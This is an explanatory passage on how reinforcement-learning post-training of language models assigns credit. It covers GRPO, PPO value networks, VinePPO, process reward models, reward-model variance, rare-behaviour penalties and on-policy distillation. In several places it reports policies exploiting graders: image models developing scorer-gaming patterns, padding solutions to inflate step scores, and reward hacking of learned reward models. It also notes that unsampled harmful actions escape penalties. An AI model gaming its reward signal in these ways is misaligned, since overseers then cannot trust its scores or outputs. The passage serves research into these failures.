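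High gradient variance can do harm even before the scorer's errors matter. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares Flow-GRPO with a less noisy method at about the same reward. Flow-GRPO's images had drifted further in style. The paper attributes this to noisy updates, which make many random changes to the model before it reaches a given reward. Later in training, Flow-GRPO's images also developed grid-like patterns that exploited the scorer, while the other method's did not. The less noisy method raised the reward faster and had fewer side effects, so slow progress on a score is no evidence that a model is changing only in the ways its overseer intended.

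## A long chain of reasoning graded once at the end

A trainer can often choose between the two gradients for simulators and image generators, but only the score-function gradient is available for a language model that solves mathematics problems. That gradient uses a single grade to assign credit across thousands of tokens of reasoning.

A well-documented example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. In mathematics, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. A second reward covered only the format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags, and DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the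 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own steps, although DeepSeek never rewarded either habit directly.

One score at the end can therefore train a model to carry out long reasoning, but it provides little information about any particular step. More samples can compensate for this, though they cannot reveal mistakes that don't change the final answer.

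### How GRPO turns one score into an update

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in the case of R1-Zero, and scores each one. It then computes an advantage for each answer i with reward r(i):

A(i) = [r(i) − mean of the group's rewards] / [standard deviation of the group's rewards]

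Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the correct answers with a weight of 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the wrong answers with a weight of 0.58.

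The group mean serves as the baseline, but it is slightly irregular because it includes each answer's own reward. A proper baseline would be the mean reward of the other seven answers, which a related method called RLOO uses, as *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) explains. For a correct answer, that mean is 1/7, so the difference is 0.857 instead of 0.75. Including an answer's own reward only shrinks every step to seven eighths of its size, for correct and wrong answers alike.

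Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If half are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch, so the later batches came from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, and caps the effect of that ratio. It also penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. The version in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a correct 500-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a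 correct 5,000-token answer. None of these adjustments provides evidence about which tokens earned the reward.

Suppose that one of the two correct answers has 5,000 tokens. Early on, the model makes an algebra mistake. It corrects the mistake and later finds the substitution that solves the problem. GRPO applies the same +1.73 to the tokens of the mistake and the tokens of the substitution, so this update makes the mistake more likely in the same situation.

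The errors in credit average out over many groups. A mistake that lowers the chance of success appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so on balance the updates make it less likely. But uniform credit makes learning slow, as Williams found.

### Why longer answers give noisier updates

A language model's answer can count as one big action or as thousands of small ones. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, withdrew an earlier suggestion that the choice affects the noise. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Write S(t) for the gradient of the log-probability of token t, T for the number of tokens and R for the final reward. If the answer is one action, the score-function estimate is

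R × [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)]

Treating each token as a separate action would credit it only with the rewards that come after it. Since the only reward comes after the last token, every token would still be credited with the full reward, and the gradient estimate would be the same as when the whole chain is treated as one action.

The variance of the estimate depends on length under either description. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so T tokens contribute T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances. With 5,000 tokens, there are about 12.5 million covariances. If these were all positive and similar in size, the variance would grow with the square of the length, which is Jang's worst case.

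A pass-or-fail reward keeps the growth slower than quadratic. Given any preceding tokens, each token's gradient S(t) averages to zero over the model's next choice, so the products of different tokens' gradients also average to zero. The average squared length of the sum therefore equals the sum of the average squared lengths, which grows in proportion to T, and multiplying by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. Suh and colleagues' bound for simulators has the same form. Quadratic growth requires something more, such as rewards that accumulate along the way, so that the total reward also grows with length.

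Even when variance grows only linearly, averaging it out can take many answers. If the earlier example had 5,000 choices instead of two, each with its own parameters and only one affecting the reward, the true gradient would have a squared length of 0.125 with the same baseline of 0.5. The 4,999 irrelevant choices would each add a variance of 0.125, about 625 in total, so it would take an average over about 5,000 answers to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

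Real answers produce less noise than this when the model is nearly certain of most tokens. A choice between options with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds about a twenty-fifth as much noise as an even one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, Zhang (2026) similarly argues that uniform credit works reasonably well on answers of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens because few of the decisions in them are critical. Zhang also cautions that no fixed multiplier relates length to noise, since the noise depends on the covariances, the baseline and the kinds of answers the model gives.

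Treating the answer as many actions would reduce the noise only if a grader could score each token or step as it came. Jang notes that developers mostly score whole answers because they have no good way of scoring individual tokens. Methods that try to score individual steps either estimate how each step changed the chance of success or have a grader judge the steps directly.

### Predicting success partway through

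PPO, the reinforcement learning method from the simulator comparisons, takes the first approach. It trains a value network, usually about as large as the model, to read a partial answer and predict the final reward. If the predictions were exact, the credit for each step could be the change in the chance of success. With invented numbers for the 5,000-token answer above, the result would be:

| Part of the answer | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance | Reward minus group mean |
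|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.25 | – | – |
| Routine setup | 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Algebra mistake | 0.05 | −0.20 | +0.75 |
| Repair of the mistake | 0.25 | +0.20 | +0.75 |
| Decisive substitution | 0.95 | +0.70 | +0.75 |
| Remaining calculation | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.75 |

The changes add up to 0.75, the difference between the final reward and the chance of success at the start. GRPO divides this entire difference by 0.433 and gives the result, +1.73, to every part of the answer.

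Actual value networks are much less accurate. PPO's λ setting controls how much the credit for a token relies on their predictions. With λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the network's prediction at that point, so the network serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token that follows. For a token 100 places from the end, the weight is about 0.6%, and the credit depends almost entirely on the network's predictions.

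In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, while PPO with λ = 1 nearly matched it. PPO thus did better when it relied less on the value network to tell steps apart. DeepSeek considers it inherently hard to predict the final reward from a partial answer in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO drops the value network, which also frees memory. But developers often run GRPO with far more answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because each answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the others.

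In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly value networks estimate the chance of success partway through an answer. They estimated the true chance by having the model finish the answer 256 times from each intermediate point. The networks were well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the results. But for most of training, the largest model's network was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. A network could do well on the usual measure just by telling easy questions from hard ones, which does not help it compare two steps in the same solution. The network's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

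### Finishing the answer many times from the middle

Unlike most environments in reinforcement learning, text lets a trainer return to any point in an answer by feeding the model everything up to that point. Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO uses this to replace the value network. At the start of each reasoning step, the model writes nine alternative endings, and the share that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success. The change in that share from before a step to after it is the advantage for every token in the step. VinePPO does not train the model on the extra endings.

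The estimates are correct on average with any number of endings, but they are noisy. When the true chance of passing is 0.5, the share of nine endings that pass has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such shares has a standard deviation of 0.24. The noise in the difference is large compared with the effect of most steps, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found to be close to zero. But it is about half the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail result, and it falls to zero once the outcome is settled. Accuracy rose as the number of endings increased from one to three to nine.

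The extra sampling paid for itself in these experiments. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On MATH, the researchers compared its running time with PPO's:

| Model | Slowdown per iteration | Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | up to 2 times | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |
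| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | up to 5 times | 9 times | 3.0 times |

VinePPO also did better on new questions at the same training accuracy, so it extracted more general skill from each training question.

These results may not carry over to today's longest answers. Suppose the model writes nine endings every 100 tokens. A 5,000-token answer then requires 450 endings averaging about 2,500 tokens each, or 1.1 million extra tokens. A 30,000-token answer, which Zhang gives as a typical length for hard competition problems, requires about 40 million. Branching at fewer points would require fewer tokens but make the credit assignment coarser.

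Other methods assign credit across the branches of a tree. *DeepSearch* (2025) runs a tree search during training and gives each node its own advantage. It attributes part of its improvement to this finer credit. DeepSeek had tried tree search for R1 but abandoned it because there were far more possible continuations than in chess, and because the search depended on a value model that was hard to train.

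Another method, which takes much less computation, keeps the single score but gives more of it to some tokens than to others, such as those the model considered unlikely. It requires no extra sampling, but a surprising token need not have affected the result. Lafuente-Mercado identifies a further problem when developers train only low-rank adapters, as many do to save memory. The adapted model's probabilities stay so close to the original's that the weights can become nearly uniform or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. Lafuente-Mercado instead proposes weighting tokens by how much the adapter changes the model's internal state. In a small test, this kept the weights from collapsing and was competitive with the other schemes on accuracy.

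### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Value networks and sampled endings both score a step by its effect on the final answer. They give high credit to a lucky guess that leads to the right number, and to an invalid step whose error cancels an earlier one. These methods reduce the noise in outcome grading but, like outcome grading, don't check whether each step is valid.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues distinguished errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning that leads to it. Outcome feedback was enough to reduce final-answer errors and required fewer labels, but keeping reasoning errors low as well required feedback on the steps, or some approximation of it. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Correctness may be all that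 matters when a user can quickly check the answer, but a user who can't check it has no good reason to rely on an answer with unsound support, even if it is correct.

An outcome grader can correct any habit that affects how often the answer passes, even one nobody thought to look for, which is how R1-Zero could learn to recheck its work. It cannot correct a habit that doesn't affect the verdict, and it strengthens whatever passes a faulty check. It also needs tasks whose answers can be graded. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is difficult to determine.

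R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single chain of thought, which made its reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. The reward for correct answers had not discouraged mixing languages and may have slightly encouraged it. An overseer who wants to read a model's reasoning therefore cannot assume that rewarding correct answers will keep it readable.

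### Grading the steps themselves

A process reward model is a network trained to grade individual steps. Lightman and colleagues made the approach prominent with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, they introduced it at scale by having people label each step of many solutions, creating the dataset PRM800K. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with first showing that step-by-step verification improves mathematical reasoning.

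Good labels are expensive, and they depend on what counts as an error. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure, following Uesato and colleagues' definition, in which an annotator looks for the first step that is either incorrect or makes the right solution unreachable unless the model revises that step. Every earlier step is labelled correct, and that step and everything after it are labelled incorrect. This works for short solutions that never recover from an error, but it suits R1-style reasoning badly, because when a model notices and repairs a mistake, the procedure would mark the repair as incorrect.

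Developers have automated the labelling by sampling endings from each step, much as VinePPO does, and marking the step as good if enough endings reach the correct answer. This is cheaper than human labelling, but a step with an invalid argument again gets a good label if the model usually reaches the right answer anyway. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones, and that combining the two kinds improves the labels.

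DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and dropped them. General reasoning does not divide naturally into steps, and it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may not be accurate enough, and manual labelling does not scale. DeepSeek also regarded reward hacking as inevitable once a learned model grades the steps, and retraining that model to keep up would have taken more resources and complicated training. It still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches. Ranking does not update the policy, so the policy cannot adapt to the grader's mistakes as it can over thousands of training updates.

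When step scores are added up, a model can cheat by padding its solution with harmless steps. Suppose a sound solution has five steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 4.5. A solution with one wrong step that scores 0.1 and ten harmless steps that each score 0.9 gets 9.1. Zhang describes a method, PURE, that values a solution by its worst remaining step instead. The padded solution then gets 0.1 and the sound one 0.9. This removes the incentive to pad, but a step that fools the grader still scores well.

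More recent papers share DeepSeek's concern but still use step-level feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that process reward models improve credit assignment but warns against relying on them naively as the main reward, because policies exploit systematic flaws in their scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with programs that check whether each operation meets a declared specification. These checks are harder to exploit but cover only what someone can specify in advance. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes the research as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether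 a step is correct.

### Tasks with a hundred turns

Despite these alternatives, most current training still uses the crude method. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found in mid-2026 that methods without a value network dominate, and that nearly all methods base credit on complete results instead of learned predictions. Some researchers argue that value networks would help more on long tasks.

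Such tasks have become common because developers now train models as agents, which search the web, run code and use other tools over many turns. According to Zhang, a typical software-repair task takes 20 to 100 or more turns and 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens, and the agent receives only one score at the end. If the agent fails because of a wrong tool call on the third turn, uniform credit penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake. Zhang reports a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained with sparse feedback settled into repeating the same safe actions. The researchers who observed it suspected that the signal was too noisy to distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

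Sampling alternative endings is also harder for agents. Returning to the middle of a mathematics solution requires only its text, but an agent may have changed files, and a website may respond differently the second time. A trainer must restore the whole environment or accept that the new endings start from a different situation. Some methods therefore go back to learned predictions. AgentPRM trains a network to predict the value of each turn, and Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as much data as a version that used sampled endings. During training, SWEET-RL's grader judges each turn using information the agent lacks, such as the correct answer.

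Other methods ask a language model to review a finished attempt and predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This avoids rerunning anything, but it measures the model's estimate of an action's effect, which may differ from the actual effect. Zhang gives a small example in which a text log cannot show whether an action helped. An agent acts on a hidden fact that never appears in the log, and every attempt succeeds. The log is consistent with the chosen action having either helped or hurt, so an overseer who has only the log cannot tell which is true, however many attempts it contains. Finding out requires restoring the same situation and trying the other action.

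## Reward models that score every likely answer alike

If every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, even if every score is right. On a mathematics problem, this happens when all attempts fail or all succeed. It also happens with a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score new ones. A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write.

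### Rare successes

In the ten-option example, a label pushed the correct logit up by 0.9, and a reward of 1 or 0 pushed it up by 0.09 on average. If a policy gives the correct option a probability p, the label's push is 1 − p and the reward's average push is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. At p = 0.001, the label's push is 0.999 and the reward's is 0.000999, a thousand times smaller.

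| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from a label | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Average push from a reward | 0.000999 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.000999 |
| Groups of eight with both successes and failures | 0.8% | 57% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The gradient from the label becomes small only when the model is nearly always right, while the gradient from the reward also becomes small when the model is nearly always wrong. The last row follows from a formula that *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives for GRPO. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group score the same is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers produces any update from the reward.

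Giving rare successes more weight helps only when the policy samples them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods by the weight they give to the gradient of p. Plain reinforcement learning uses a weight of 1 for every question. The weight in the paper's own method, MaxRL, approaches 1/p as the number of samples grows, which would restore the label's push of 1 − p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its weight is about 1/√p when p is small. At p = 0.001, GRPO's average push would be 0.032 with very large groups, but it is about 0.0026 with groups of eight, because nearly all of those groups contain no success.

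### A limit on the gradient

Language models write long answers, and reward models give scores anywhere on a scale. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit that covers this general case. For any one prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1,

length of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × STD^(2/3)

The gradient is of the expected reward for the prompt. L is the number of tokens in an answer. γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can move the logits, across all partial answers. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. If L and γ stay the same, dividing STD by 1,000 divides the limit by 100. The average reward is not in the formula, so a policy can get stuck whether its average reward is low or high.

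The proof splits the answers into those whose reward is more than c from the average and the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have a total probability of at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ × STD²/c² to the gradient. The rest have nearly equal rewards and contribute at most 2Lγ × c. Setting c = STD^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to STD^(2/3), and their sum is the limit.

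The power of 2/3 comes from this way of splitting the answers. The covariance inequality used for the ten options gives a tighter bound, √L × γ × STD, because the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. Under either bound, the gradient goes to zero as the rewards become equal.

Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPO.

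### When every likely answer is equally bad

Razin and colleagues tested how common the problem is on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven, many prompts had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation close to zero. Two of these datasets are NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, and ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in a sentence. Before further training, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their likely outputs scored equally badly.

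Reinforcement learning tended to change the average reward less on prompts whose initial rewards varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16.

Noisy gradient estimates could also explain this pattern, because a language model can write far more texts than anyone can sample. To test this, the researchers built tasks with few enough outputs to compute the gradient exactly. They trained image and text classifiers to spread their probability evenly over several labels for each example. They then changed the correct label of some examples to one outside that set, with a reward of 1 for the new label and −1 for any other. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach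 a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, because the gradients were tiny. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

The paper also proves that, for a simple linear classifier trained in very small steps, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/STD² to get such an example right, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/STD). With rewards of 1 and −1, STD² is 4p(1 − p). Lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the lower bound for reinforcement learning about a thousand times as large, but only roughly doubles the upper bound for supervised training.

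### A short supervised phase first

Razin and colleagues tried the usual remedies for stuck training (larger steps, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output), but these did not solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10, and none of the nine alternative settings got above 0.08. When they first trained the model on labelled answers and then switched to reinforcement learning, it reached 0.54.

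The supervised phase can be short, because it only has to make some good answers likely enough for the policy to sample them. On some datasets, a phase with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training steps led to 96% of the reward achieved with a full phase. The number of prompts with a near-zero reward standard deviation also fell considerably, which supports this explanation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero could skip the supervised phase because its starting model already solved some of the problems, so many of its groups contained both right and wrong answers.

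These experiments used small models, and none used a reward model trained on human judgements. Some of the same researchers tested the idea with such reward models in a later paper.

### Accurate but slow to learn from

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a correctly ranked pair with scores of 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as one with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Reward variance depends entirely on these gaps, since it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

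Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the reward model's own score and the true reward it is meant to predict. The bound holds because low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

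A second theorem shows that accuracy cannot make up for low variance. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises as slowly as one likes, and a very inaccurate one with which it rises quickly. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but squeezes all the scores into a tiny range. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and scores near 0 to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 100 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 2%, but it gives its top score to the answer the policy should learn to give. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

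Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The second also assumes a tabular policy, in which every complete answer has its own logit, so learning about one answer does not generalize to similar ones. None of these assumptions holds for real language models, so experiments are needed to test whether the theorems' conclusions still apply.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked answers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a strong reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models to predict its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the dataset. They made a sixth by keeping ArmoRM's rankings but shrinking the separation between its scores. Before measuring variance, they put all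 the scores on a common scale. Four of the six are in this table, along with the true reward:

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
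| True reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with little separation between answers raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but the experiment covered only a handful of reward models and deliberately included an accurate one with low variance.

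More accurate reward models have an advantage in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less change.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant amplifies the noise along with the signal, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the trends. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences within each group, so scores of 0.500 and 0.501 in a group of two produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. This helps if the difference of 0.001 reflects a real difference in quality, but if it comes from error in the reward model, the policy learns from that error as strongly as it would from a difference of 1.

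### Large differences in the wrong direction

Further experiments used policies from the Pythia and Llama families and four publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance makes a policy improve quickly on the reward model's score, whether or not that score is accurate.

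The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, in line with a third theorem in the paper. A reward model may separate the answers of a weak policy well but give nearly equal scores to those of a stronger one. Testing a reward model on a fixed benchmark is therefore not enough to predict how well it will train a particular policy, or the same policy later in training. Its accuracy and reward variance both need to be measured on the policy's current answers.

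Only the order of the scores matters when a reward model just picks the best of several finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. A reward model that is good at picking answers can therefore still be a poor training signal.

Reward variance is not a complete guide either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a policy with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and other answers worth −1. The gradient on each answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so if the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, its logit grows faster than that of the excellent one. The policy then gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so nearly all its samples score 0.8 and the gradient nearly disappears. The rarer the excellent answer is at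 the start, the longer the policy stays stuck. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, so here an error in the reward speeds up learning.

This affects the common practice of giving partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave a reward only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at first, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both versions tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the strict reward failed.

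They also designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. Across 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore still have to train a policy with a reward model to find out how well it works.

### Choosing prompts with mixed results

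A trainer can also raise reward variance without changing the grader, by choosing prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The simplest method generates a group of answers and discards it if all the scores are equal, but this wastes the compute used to generate the discarded answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead train a small second network to predict the standard deviation of the rewards from the question alone, so the prediction also works for questions the policy has never tried.

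The tests used OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than three million mathematics problems. With the new method, five models needed 28% to 64% fewer updates to match the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Each method had eight processors, but the new method had to use one for its second network. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached a final accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 48.3% under GRPO.

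Choosing only the prompts with the highest predicted variance has drawbacks. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that an estimated success rate near one half may mean that a prompt produces mixed results, or that the estimator has little information about it. *DARE* (2026) keeps some easy and hard prompts in training to reduce the risk that the model forgets easy skills. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that selecting by variance alone makes the direction of updates unstable. It pairs a hard prompt that the model occasionally solves with an easy one that it occasionally fails. On the 2025 AIME, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 22.2% with this method, compared with 16.8% when two prompts were chosen by variance.

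Selection cannot help with problems that the policy never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small model either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on these, the reward signal vanished, and the updates came mainly from the penalty for moving away from the original model. A trainer can sometimes make unsolved problems useful by starting the policy partway through a solution. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a family of such methods, which differ in how they choose the starting points.

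Researchers are applying the same ideas to tasks without checkable answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that keeps revising its grading criteria during training so that they still distinguish between answers as the policy improves. However, scores may also vary because the grader is inconsistent, so selecting prompts for high variance could favour the prompts it judges least reliably.

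### Behaviour that the policy never samples

The p(1 − p) calculation applies to penalties as well as rewards. Suppose an overseer scores a harmful action −1 and everything else 0. If the policy takes the action with probability p, the average push on its logit is −p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is one in a million. In 100,000 training answers, there is about a 90% chance that the action never occurs and the overseer never penalises it. If the probability stayed the same in deployment, a billion answers would contain the action about a thousand times.

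Shang and colleagues prove that even with exact gradients, computed over every possible answer, changing the rewards of sufficiently unlikely answers has almost no effect on the trained policy. They therefore call wrong rewards for such answers benign. The result is less reassuring for an overseer, because a correct penalty for a very unlikely answer has just as little effect. The proof covers only a limited amount of training, and for longer training, the answers must be less likely at the start.

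The probability of a rare answer can still change indirectly, because the policy uses the same parameters for different answers. Penalising a similar answer that the policy does sample may make the rare one less likely, and rewarding it may make the rare one more likely. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the direction and size of this effect depend on how similar the network's internal features are for the two answers. The overseer usually does not know this in advance and cannot infer it from the reward on the sampled answers.

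Supervised training avoids this problem if someone can write the right response, because a label works even if the policy would never have produced that response. To use a penalty instead, the overseer must find prompts that make the harmful action common enough for the policy to sample it. Without such prompts, a policy that scores perfectly on every sampled answer might never cause harm, or might cause it only in situations that training did not include.

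## A teacher model that scores every token

The labels for supervised training often come from a stronger model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the basic version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. This gives the student a training signal at every token, but only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, and its errors compound.

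In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and the teacher model scores every token of it. The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but gets thousands of scores per answer instead of one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it.

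### From the teacher's probabilities to an update

Both models read the same text so far, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. Write p(v) for the student's probability of token v and q(v) for the teacher's. The usual measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the student often samples tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The sum is an average over tokens sampled from the student, so a single sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of it.

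*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) describes the training loop. The student generates answers, and the software records log p, the log-probability the student gave each token. The teacher then computes its own log-probability, log q, for the same tokens in one forward pass, without generating any text. The difference, log q − log p, becomes the token's advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. A token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher gets an advantage of −2.3, while a token with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 gets +1.1.

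The method is therefore a hybrid. Its signal is as dense as that of supervised training, but it updates the parameters with the score-function gradient, so the teacher provides only a number for each token and no derivative.

In the ten-option example, suppose the teacher gives the correct option a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the student gives every option 0.1. The advantage is +2.21 for the correct option and −2.30 for the others. Subtracting the average leaves +4.06 and −0.45, which are the pass-or-fail weights of 0.9 and −0.1 multiplied by 4.51. This scales the signal and the noise equally, so for a single choice the teacher's score is no more precise than a grade. The teacher's scores help in long answers. In an answer of 5,000 tokens, each token has its own score, so its credit no longer includes the noise from the other 4,999.

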